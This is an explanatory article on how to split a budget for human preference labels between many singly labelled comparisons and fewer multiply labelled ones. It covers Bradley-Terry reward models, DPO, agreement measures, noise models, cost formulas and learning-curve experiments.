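# One label per comparison or several: how to spend an annotation budget on preference data

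## What is the choice, and how have preference datasets been labelled?

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt people judge to be better. Developers use it to train language models to write the kind of answer people favour, and to test whether one model's answers beat another's. A prompt with its two responses is called a comparison. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads both responses and picks the better one, and that judgement is a label. Labels cost money, so whoever collects them has to choose between one label on each of many comparisons and several labels on each of fewer.

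Suppose a budget covers 12,000 labels. One team prepares 12,000 comparisons and has one annotator judge each, while another prepares 4,000 and has three annotators judge each. If N is the number of comparisons and K is the number of labels on each, both teams use N × K = 12,000 labels. The first design is sparse labelling (K = 1), and the second is dense labelling (K of two or more). In this example, sparse labelling gives the model three times as many prompts and responses to learn from, but no second annotator can correct a mistaken label. Dense labelling lets two careful annotators outvote a careless one and shows which comparisons annotators disagree on. A team can also mix the two designs. For example, it could collect three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons and one on each of another 9,000, which also uses 12,000 labels. The share of comparisons with more than one label, here 10%,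 is the overlap.

Someone has to find each prompt and produce its responses before annotators see them, so the first plan, which needs 24,000 responses, costs somewhat more than the second, which needs 8,000.

### From a label to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) collected summaries of Reddit posts from several models and from the people who wrote the posts. They asked annotators which of two summaries of the same post was better, and used the labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and outputs a numerical score for the summary. They then tuned the summarising model to write summaries that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

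A label records only which response won, while a reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so as to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this quantity, averaged over all labels:

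loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the model scores A two points above B, a label for A adds 0.13 to the loss and a label for B adds 2.13. A label that contradicts the model's scores therefore has a large effect on them, whether the label is correct or the annotator misread the text.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe Bradley-Terry as the de facto standard for this job and note that a binary pick shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly. With K = 1, the reward model has to infer strength by generalising across comparisons, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers sorted comparisons by the gap between the two scores and checked how often people had picked the higher-scoring response. The results for a model trained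 only on helpfulness labels lay close to the Bradley-Terry curve, while a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly under-confident. A large set of single labels can therefore teach a model how evenly people split on a kind of comparison, though not how they split on any particular one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels and skips the separate reward model. The starting point is the objective that Stiennon and colleagues gave their summarising model: the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage. Call that earlier model π_ref and the strength of the penalty β. For any reward r, the model π that does best on this objective has a known form, in which π(y|x), the probability of response y to prompt x, is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

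r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry loss yields a loss on the language model itself:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

DPO training raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, with the earlier model as the baseline. It still takes a winner and a loser as input, so the choice between one label per comparison and several arises for DPO just as it does for a reward model. Both methods need a rule for combining three labels that disagree.

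### Four numbers behind the size of a dataset

The number of labels in a dataset factors in two ways:

labels = prompts × response pairs per prompt × annotators per pair

labels = annotators × labels per annotator

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, shows how far these numbers can come apart. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed an annotator between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 training prompts produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Usually only one person had ranked them. (Ouyang and colleagues use the letter K for the number of responses in a ranking, which has nothing to do with the number of annotators.)

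The pairs from one ranking also carry much less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt as a block prevented this. Ranking more responses to the same prompt is therefore a separate way to use an annotator's time, and it doesn't replace adding a new prompt or getting a second annotator's judgement.

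The number of labels each annotator gives matters because a model can learn the habits of the people who labelled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out annotators 69.6% of the time. The gap is small, but the annotators were all hired through similar channels. Raising K from one to three with the same few dozen people would not broaden the pool of annotators.

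### Two reasons for a split vote

Anthropic's annotators often preferred responses that contained web links, including links that did not work. An annotator who had clicked on a broken link would presumably have chosen differently. This is label noise, which is variation that comes from mistakes or inattention. Annotators can also disagree because they want different things, without either making a mistake, which is preference heterogeneity. For example, one reader wants the shortest summary that conveys the point and another wants every important detail. Stiennon and colleagues accept that either a shorter or a longer summary may be better, depending on the trade-off one wants.

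Noise and heterogeneity among annotators can both produce a two-to-one vote. If the cause is noise, extra labels help to find the answer that the annotators would accept on a second look. If the annotators have different preferences, no such answer exists, and extra labels measure how many annotators hold each view. A single label can't show either kind of split. Extra labels also don't correct an error that every annotator makes. For example, if three annotators all fail to click on a dead link, all three labels will reflect the same mistake.

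### Labelling designs of the main datasets

The early datasets mostly had one label per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one "in order to maximize label throughput", though about 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, to keep the annotators calibrated with one another. They chose to label more comparisons even though they knew that repetition improved the labels. Where enough shared comparisons existed, the most frequent of three labels matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label.

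Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons "for cost reasons" and listed this as a limitation. They wrote that repeated labels could help find where contractors disagree and where a single model is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

Workers labelled Anthropic's data while chatting with a model. At each turn, a worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful one (or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one) and continued the conversation. The person who wrote the prompt also labelled the replies, so in practice each comparison got one label (K = 1). Anthropic's researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the dataset about as valuable as a smaller one checked more intensively. It contains about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

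Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is sparse for a similar reason. Visitors to this public website put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Lambert's *Preference Data* notes that they can also declare a tie. Each visitor brings a new prompt, so pairs of models accumulate many votes, but an individual comparison normally gets just one.

NVIDIA had one annotator rate each response in its first HelpSteer dataset. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) it required at least three, because initial explorations indicated that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. Annotators saw the two responses to a prompt one after the other, but rated each on five-point scales instead of picking a winner. If the three helpfulness ratings lay more than two points apart, two more annotators rated the response. Responses received 3.41 annotators on average, which implies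 that about a fifth went to the full five. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped about 10% of the samples because the annotators still differed too much, and discarded roughly half of all annotations overall. These figures suggest that NVIDIA collected about six ratings for every response it released, so a published count of three labels per response can greatly understate how many were collected.

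A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. This difference does not isolate the effect of the extra annotators, because the prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the annotation process also changed.

Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), asked three to five annotators for direct preferences and again kept the three that agreed best. It also removed every sample for which even one annotator judged neither response valid. Lambert counts the HelpSteer line as the largest recent human preference data released for models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Little is known about how the leading companies now handle repeated labels.

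Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, built MultiPref for research on which comparisons should go to people and which to a model. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes more than 10,000 comparisons, with prompts from various open sources, labelled both by workers on the recruitment platform Prolific and by GPT-4. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 189 annotators who labelled an average of 225 examples each. That makes about 42,500 human labels, or roughly four per comparison.

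| Dataset | K | Comparisons | Annotators | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Usually 1, with a shared pool | 64,832 | At least 21 | 72% between annotators |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly 1 | All pairs from rankings of 4–9 responses to 33,207 prompts | About 40 | 72.6% between annotators |
| Helpful and harmless, Anthropic | 1 | About 162,000 | Total not given; about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data at one stage | About 63% between workers and researchers |
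| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5, three kept | 10,681 pairs of rated responses | About 1,000 | Weighted kappa 0.79 for helpfulness, after filtering |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 3 to 5, three kept | 40,476 | – | Weighted kappa above 0.8 in every subset, after filtering |
| MultiPref, Miranda and *Diverging Preferences* | About 4 | More than 10,000 | 189 | – |

One dataset can also use both designs. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) uses one label per response in its training set, "to maximize diversity", and three per response in its development and test sets. The idea is that a training set can tolerate some wrong labels if its examples are varied enough, but a test set needs reliable labels.

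### What an agreement rate measures

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators make the same choice. It is easy to understand, and it flatters tasks with few options, because two people who guess between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers chose the best of four texts and agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues chose between two summaries and agreed with each other 73% of the time. If people use every option equally often, chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two, so the two kappas are almost identical, at 0.47 and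 0.46. By the same arithmetic, the 72.6% for InstructGPT corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26.

A measure of agreement between ratings also needs to account for the size of each disagreement, because 3 and 4 are closer than 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 3 against 4. In their first round of collection, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465, similar to that of OpenAI's annotators. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed untrusted annotators and kept only the three closest ratings, and to 0.791 after they also dropped the samples with the widest spread.

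That rise reflects both better work and selection, and the published figures do not separate the two. Discarding disagreements raises the agreement a team reports. The high values for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 describe only the labels that were kept, so comparing them with InstructGPT's 72.6% does not prove that NVIDIA's annotators agreed more. Discarding disagreements may also remove real differences between annotators along with noise, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they note that annotators can differ because of subjectivity or individual preference.

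A low kappa can mean that the responses hardly differed. When almost all ratings fall at one end of the scale, annotators would often agree by chance, so even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. In HelpSteer2, kappa for coherence was only 0.428 after all the filtering, although nearly every response was coherent (the average rating was 3.64 out of 4).

### Where disagreement comes from

If some comparisons are ambiguous by nature, a team could find them and give them extra labels. If disagreement depends more on the wording of the task or on the people, it is less clear that extra labels on particular comparisons would help. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes by having the same people label the same data in two formats. They drew 720 items from Anthropic's data, half helpful and half harmless, and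 recruited 33 annotators from a graduate course in computer science. In one format, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose one of the two responses or neither, and marked how much better the winner was. The same two annotators judged each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

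Agreement between the two annotators hardly depended on the format. When choosing directly, they picked the same option for 59% of the items, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. The preferences that Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred from their ratings agreed for 54%, with a kappa of 0.38. This is evidence against the common belief that people find it easier to compare than to rate. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* appears to show the opposite, with 57.3% agreement for direct comparisons and 44.2% for ratings. But much of that gap may come from ties, because ratings left 19.5% of its pairs tied, compared with 8.5% for direct comparisons, and a tie from only one annotator counts as a disagreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev counted "no preference" as compatible with either choice, agreement in their own data was higher for ratings (86%) than for direct choices (81%).

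More surprisingly, individual annotators expressed the same preference about the same item in both formats only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. This was only a little higher than the agreement between different annotators.

The two formats also differed in which items were hard. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators differed by at least three points, as they did on roughly a tenth of the items in each format. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, and the sizes of the disagreements correlated at only 0.2 between formats. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item.

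The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. The same two people judged each item both times, so a settled difference in what they wanted should have shown up twice, and mostly it did not. This is good reason to doubt that a fixed set of ambiguous comparisons accounts for most strong disagreement, at least among 33 students given deliberately loose instructions. But nobody repeated the same format, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the format and how much to annotators who would have changed sides on another day anyway.

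Two of its secondary results bear on a labelling budget. Leaving out the ambiguous items, 13% of the total for direct choices, raised the weighted kappa on the strength-of-preference scores from 0.43 to 0.72 with the same annotators, so much of a figure like HelpSteer2's could come from filtering. Dsouza and Kovatchev also pooled the labels from both formats, giving each item four. On the ambiguous items, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can handle more than two annotators, rose from −0.69 to −0.11. The annotators were no longer directly opposed, but the two extra labels did not produce a clear answer.

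Changing the question sometimes helps more than collecting extra labels. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, and 69.00% and 66.53% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Some of the original disagreement evidently arose because annotators weighed the two qualities differently in their overall preference. Asking three annotators the overall question would have recorded that disagreement as a split vote without revealing the reason for it.

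## How much does a second label on the same comparison add?

Suppose that one response in each comparison really is better, and that every annotator picks it with probability q, whatever the comparison and whatever the other annotators chose. (People who want different things don't fit this description, and a later section deals with them.) A vote of three annotators goes the right way if all three are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of those cases has probability q²(1 − q). The accuracy of the vote is therefore

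q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

*Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) gives the formula for any odd number of annotators. The same formula yields the last column of this table.

| Accuracy of one annotator (q) | Vote of three | Gain over one annotator | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.025 | 0.593 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.084 | 0.837 |
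| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.072 | 0.991 |

The gain from three annotators equals q(1 − q)(2q − 1), where q is each annotator's accuracy. It peaks at just under 0.1 when q is about 0.79. The gain is small when annotators are close to guessing, because they have little knowledge to combine, and when they are very accurate, because there are few mistakes to correct.

A second label alone doesn't make a vote more accurate. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote of two annotators is right with probability q² + q(1 − q) = q, the same as for one annotator. But the second label does show which labels are more likely to be right. With q = 0.7, two annotators agree on 58% of comparisons, and the response they agree on is the better one 84% of the time.

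### Shared mistakes and unequal annotators

Voting helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that on half of the comparisons all three annotators give the same answer, right or wrong, because they notice the same detail, and that they judge independently on the rest. The vote then brings only half the gain over a single label. If each annotator is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7), the vote is right 74.2% of the time, instead of 78.4% with full independence. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) uses a theoretical model with the extreme case, in which a worker who sees the same item twice gives the same answer twice, so a second label from the same person adds no information.

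Differences in difficulty between comparisons also reduce the gain from voting. If annotators are right 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and guess on the other half, their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of three is right only 73.6% of the time. Voting makes the labels worse on comparisons that mislead most people. If three annotators are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35% of the time.

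The summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, so the formula predicts 81% for a majority vote of three, but the vote matched only 77% of the time. The researchers' own errors could explain most of this gap. They agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so even a perfect vote would often fail to match their choices. Allowing for independent errors by the researchers at the rate this agreement implies lowers the prediction to about 78%, which leaves little of the gap to attribute to mistakes the annotators shared.

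The formula also assumes that all annotators are equally accurate. Ipeirotis and colleagues consider three annotators with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. For p = 0.7, their majority vote is more accurate than the best annotator alone only if d is below about 0.087. With accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, while the best annotator alone is right 80% of the time and costs a third as much.

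### From accuracy to training signal

To weigh a vote of three labels on one comparison against single labels on three comparisons, we need a common unit for the number of labels and their quality. The theory of learning from noisy labels provides a rough one.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the argument, which goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose a model picks the wrong response on a share e of comparisons, and the labels are right with probability q. The model disagrees with a label if the label is right and the model is wrong, or the other way round:

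disagreement = q × e + (1 − q) × (1 − e) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × e

Take two reward models that are wrong on 20% and 30% of comparisons. Perfect labels would show a gap of 10 percentage points between them. With q = 0.7, the models disagree with 38% and 42% of the labels, so the gap is only 4 points. The better model still comes out ahead on average, but noise has shrunk the gap by the factor 2q − 1 = 0.4. The random error in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a gap 0.4 times as large therefore takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels, which makes each label worth 0.16 of a perfect one. In general,

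signal per training example = (2q − 1)²

If each label is correct with probability q = 0.7, one label on a comparison gives a signal of (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. Adding two more labels to the same comparison and taking the majority vote raises accuracy to 0.784 and doubles the signal to (2 × 0.784 − 1)² = 0.32. Using those two labels on new comparisons instead triples the total signal to 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. A team that labels each comparison twice and drops those on which the labels differ gets an average signal of 0.28 per pair of labels, compared with 0.32 from labeling two comparisons once each.

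On this measure, single labels win at every q as long as new comparisons are free. The signal from a vote of three, divided by the signal from one label, is

[(3 − (2q − 1)²) / 2]²

and this never exceeds 2.25, whereas three single labels always give three times the signal of one.

The measure depends on strong assumptions. Mistakes must be independent and equally likely on every comparison, but in practice people make more of them when the responses are close. Each new comparison must be as useful as the last, so the measure ignores diminishing returns. The learner must also find the model that disagrees with the fewest labels, and training a large neural network does this only approximately. Finally, the theorem behind the measure gives only an upper bound on the number of examples needed for learning, so the measure doesn't give the exact tradeoff between quantity and quality.

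Other theoretical results also favour single labels, with qualifications. Heinecke and Reyzin compare learning from single noisy labels with first collecting enough votes on each example to make every label almost certainly correct. Both plans need a total number of labels that grows with 1/(2q − 1)², but voting needs slightly more because of logarithmic factors. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, derive an error bound for a training algorithm that also estimates each worker's accuracy. The bound favours one label per example when unlabelled examples are free and worker quality exceeds a threshold. The simple measure has no such threshold, so it may overstate the value of single labels when annotators are inaccurate, as some of the learning curves in the next section suggest.

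### Adding the cost of preparation

New comparisons are rarely free. Ipeirotis and colleagues add up the cost of a dataset as the number of examples times the cost of preparing one, plus the number of labels times the price of a label. Let c be the cost of preparing a comparison, measured in labels. For example, c = 2 means that finding the prompt and producing the responses costs as much as two labels. A comparison with one label then costs c + 1, and a comparison with three labels costs c + 3. With q = 0.7, the two plans give the same signal for the money when

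0.16 / (c + 1) = 0.3226 / (c + 3)

0.16c + 0.48 = 0.3226c + 0.3226

0.1574 = 0.1626c

c = 0.97

The vote breaks even when preparing a comparison costs about as much as labelling it once. Below that point single labels are the better buy, and above it the vote is. The same algebra gives very different answers for other annotators:

| q | Signal from three single labels | Signal from one vote of three | Break-even preparation cost, in labels |
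|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

As q approaches one half, the break-even cost of preparation falls towards 0.6 labels but never below it. If preparation costs less than that, a vote of three isn't worth the money, however poor the annotators are. The break-even cost is higher when annotators make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, where annotators with q = 0.7 gave identical answers on half of the comparisons, it is 3.3 labels.

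### When the labels stay separate

A majority vote treats a result of two to one the same as three to nothing. Training can instead use every label as a separate observation, which changes the value of extra labels. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) work out that value for a simple form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. The probability p that response A beats response B then depends on the weights and on the difference d between the two lists of features.

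Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines the weights. With many labels, its inverse gives the variance of the estimated weights. In this model each label adds

p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

where d dᵀ, the outer product, is the table of every entry of d multiplied by every other. A second label on the same comparison adds exactly the same table again. Nothing is lost through voting, but the new information lies entirely in a direction that the first label already measured.

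For example, suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and a team can afford two labels. There are two comparisons, and annotators are evenly divided on each, so p(1 − p) = 0.25 for both. The responses in the first comparison differ only by one unit of accuracy, so d = (1, 0). The responses in the second differ only by one unit of brevity, so d = (0, 1).

| Design | Information on the accuracy weight | Information on the brevity weight |
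|---|---|---|
| Two labels on the first comparison | 0.50 | 0 |
| One label on each comparison | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total is the same, but the first design gives no information about brevity, however many labels we buy. With 200 labels on the first comparison, the standard error of the accuracy weight falls to 0.14, but the brevity weight remains unknown. With 100 labels on each comparison, both weights have a standard error of 0.20. Only the second design lets us predict which response annotators will prefer when one is more accurate and the other is shorter.

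A dataset can't measure more independent directions than it has comparisons, which is a serious limit for a reward model with thousands of features. The limit matters much less once comparisons cover every direction many times. If a team draws its comparisons at random from one large pool, 4,000 comparisons with three labels each contain on average the same Fisher information as 12,000 with one label each, and they cost less to prepare. Repeated labels can therefore also be the better choice under the linear model, but this relies on the model's assumption that people split in the same way on any two comparisons with the same feature differences. Real comparisons have peculiarities that no list of features captures, and only new comparisons can average those out.

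The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, whereas (2q − 1)² is zero at q = 0.5. A low q means that annotators often miss the right answer, while a p near 0.5 means that attentive people disagree, which is evidence that the two scores are close. Even in the Bradley-Terry model, if careless annotators press the wrong button at random with probability 1 − q, the information from an evenly balanced comparison is multiplied by (2q − 1)².

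Majority voting also discards information in this model. Three separate labels carry a third more information than their majority vote when the comparison is evenly balanced, and almost twice as much when 80% of people prefer one response (p = 0.8). Voting also exaggerates preferences. In the 80% case, the preferred response wins 90% of three-person votes, so a reward model trained on those votes would learn a score gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) points out that nobody can reliably recover the original weights from votes without knowing how many labels went into each vote and how scores translate into choices.

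### A formula for the best number of labels

Survey statisticians face a similar problem in two-stage sampling, where they must decide, for example, how many schools to visit and how many pupils to question in each. In preference data, the comparisons correspond to schools and the labels to pupils. The aim is to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer model A's responses to model B's.

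Each comparison has its own probability that A wins. Labels on the same comparison vary because annotators don't all choose alike, which gives the within-comparison variance, V_within. The win probabilities also differ from one comparison to the next, which gives the between-comparison variance, V_between. With N comparisons and K independent labels on each,

variance of the estimated average = V_between / N + V_within / (N × K)

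Extra labels on the same comparisons reduce only the second term. If the budget is B labels and each comparison costs c + K, the team can afford N = B / (c + K) comparisons. Substituting this gives

B × variance = (V_between + V_within / K) × (c + K)

= c × V_between + V_within + K × V_between + c × V_within / K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

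K* = √((preparation cost / label cost) × (within-comparison variance / between-comparison variance))

Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 on half of the comparisons and 0.2 on the other half. The within-comparison variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both groups. Each group is 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the between-comparison variance is 0.3² = 0.09. If preparation costs the same as a label, K* = √(0.16/0.09) = 1.33. If it costs four times as much, K* doubles to 2.67. K has to be a whole number, so the best choice is whichever whole number on either side of K* gives the lower B × variance in the formula above.

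| Labels per comparison (K) | Preparation costs one label | Preparation costs four labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 1.020 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 1.040 |

One label per comparison is best when preparing a comparison costs as much as one label, and three are best when it costs as much as four. Small departures from the best number of labels hardly matter. In the first case, collecting two labels instead of one raises the variance by only 2% for the same budget. In the second, collecting one instead of three raises it by 25%.

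There is also a direct test for each extra label. Going from K labels to K + 1 pays if

c × V_within / V_between > K(K + 1)

so the product on the left has to exceed 2 for a second label and 6 for a third.

An agreement rate is enough for a first estimate of the two variances. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response in a comparison, two annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the within-comparison variance is half the disagreement rate. If each side wins about half of the labels overall, the two variances add up to 0.25. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators then implies a within-comparison variance of 0.137 and a between-comparison variance of 0.113. For a test set with this agreement rate, a second label is worth buying when preparing a comparison costs more than about 1.65 times as much as a label, and a third when it costs more than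 about 5 times as much. A team can't separate the two variances without repeated labels, so labeling a few comparisons more than once is useful even if most get only one label.

The formula is only a guide for training a reward model, because it minimises the error of one average, while a reward model has to learn how preferences change from one comparison to the next. Variation between comparisons adds error to an estimated average, but much of it is what the reward model needs to learn, and a new comparison may cover a kind of prompt the model has never seen. The formula leaves out this benefit, so it probably gives too many repeats while the model is still learning quickly from new comparisons. Later, when new comparisons bring little improvement, cleaner labels may be worth more than the formula implies. The best number of labels per comparison also depends on how training uses the repeated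 labels and on whether the same few annotators supply them all, because their shared habits don't average out as K grows.

### What labels and comparisons cost

Published prices for a human preference label on text range from about $0.10 to $0.70. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large preference dataset project, estimates that each comparison costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Some of the paper's authors labelled without pay, so the lower figures may understate what the work would cost elsewhere. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 for a comparison with three annotators, or ¥2.1 (roughly $0.30) per label. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Amazon Mechanical Turk workers earned $18 an hour and made 2,000 choices between responses and 4,000 ratings of single responses. The total was $1,000, or about $0.17 and half a minute of work per judgement.

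*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) based its figure of $0.67 per comparison on Google Cloud's list price for classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, and the average length of a comparison of two summaries, 304 words. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) later cited the $0.67 as a cost the project had incurred, but it was an estimate that left out the training of annotators.

Quicker judgements cost less. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) uses a rate of $0.05 for choosing between two images. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers classified TikTok comments for $0.083 each, a simpler task than comparing two long answers.

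When a model writes the responses and the prompts already exist, preparing a comparison costs very little compared with labeling it. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each answer that GPT-4o wrote to a school mathematics problem, so two answers cost less than a twentieth of even a 10-cent label. The text-to-image project estimates $185.60 for 232,000 images, so a pair costs about 3% as much as a human choice between them. Both figures are far below 0.6 of the price of a label, the lowest preparation cost at which a vote of three could be worthwhile on the signal measure.

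Preparation becomes expensive when people have to write the material. Raghavendra and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a training example written by a person. If a new prompt costs that much and a label costs $0.10 to $0.70, preparation costs as much as 0.7 to 10 labels. The ratio could be high for prompts that only a specialist can write. For instance, if one doctor needs 20 minutes to write a realistic case and another needs 5 minutes to choose between two answers, preparation costs as much as four labels at equal hourly pay. An alternative to buying a second label on the same pair is to produce more responses to the same case, which would spread the cost of writing it over several comparisons.

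Long agent transcripts, in which a model works through a task over many steps with software tools, can be expensive to prepare because someone may have to build a working environment for the task, and the model has to run in it twice to produce a pair. But long transcripts also take longer to read, which makes each label more expensive. Suppose two runs cost $6 in total and an annotator on $18 an hour takes 10 minutes to judge them. Each label then costs $3, so preparation costs as much as two labels, which is enough to justify a three-label vote at q = 0.7. If the annotator needs 40 minutes, each label costs $12, preparation costs only half as much as a label, and single labels are again the better use of the budget.

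Cheap automatic labels also change the ratio. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 for a preference label from GPT-4o, about a quarter of the price of two new answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a much larger project, tried to generate new responses to its collected prompts but could not afford to, so it used existing pairs and had language models do most of the labelling. If preparing a comparison cost four times as much as a label, the formulas would favour several labels per comparison, but only if the labels were independent. A language model asked again may repeat its first mistake, like the worker in Heinecke and Reyzin's model who always gives the same answer to the same item.

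## What did classification experiments find about new examples and repeated labels?

The formulas in the previous section assume that a learner gets the full value out of every label. Real learners often don't, and since 2008 researchers have tested how much this matters using classifiers, which are models that sort items into fixed categories such as spam and not spam. The usual rules of thumb come from this work. They are to label each example once if annotators are good or new examples are cheap, and to relabel otherwise. Most of the models were tiny by today's standards. The tasks also had right answers, so researchers could corrupt the labels at a chosen rate and then test the trained model against the correct ones.

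### The first learning curves

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, hid the correct labels in 12 datasets of roughly 1,000 to 8,600 examples. Each label they obtained was correct with probability q. They trained a decision tree, which classifies an example through a series of tests on its features, and measured its accuracy on held-out examples with correct labels.

On a mushroom dataset, the tree learned to classify perfectly from correct labels. With noisier labels it improved more slowly, and at q = 0.5 it learned nothing. Buying new examples moves the tree along the learning curve for its current label quality, while buying repeated labels moves it to a higher curve. For example, a majority vote of three labels with q = 0.7 puts the tree nearly on the curve for q = 0.8. The steeper the current curve, the more new examples help compared with repeated labels.

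Sheng and colleagues show that either repeated labels or new examples can work better when new examples cost nothing beyond their label. With 100 mushrooms and q = 0.6, further labels on the same mushrooms raised accuracy faster than labels on new ones. With 50 mushrooms and q = 0.8, labelling new mushrooms worked better, because repeated labelling soon corrected almost every label on the original 50, and 50 examples were too few to learn the rest of the task.

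They then made each new example cost as much as three labels (c = 3) and compared one label per example with five. At q = 0.6, a majority vote of five gave the more accurate tree on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The signal measure from the previous section predicts this. A vote of five is right 68% of the time, which gives a signal of 0.133 for a cost of eight labels. A single label gives 0.04 for a cost of four, so the vote gives about 67% more signal per unit of cost. At q = 0.8, repeated labelling also became more attractive as preparation costs rose.

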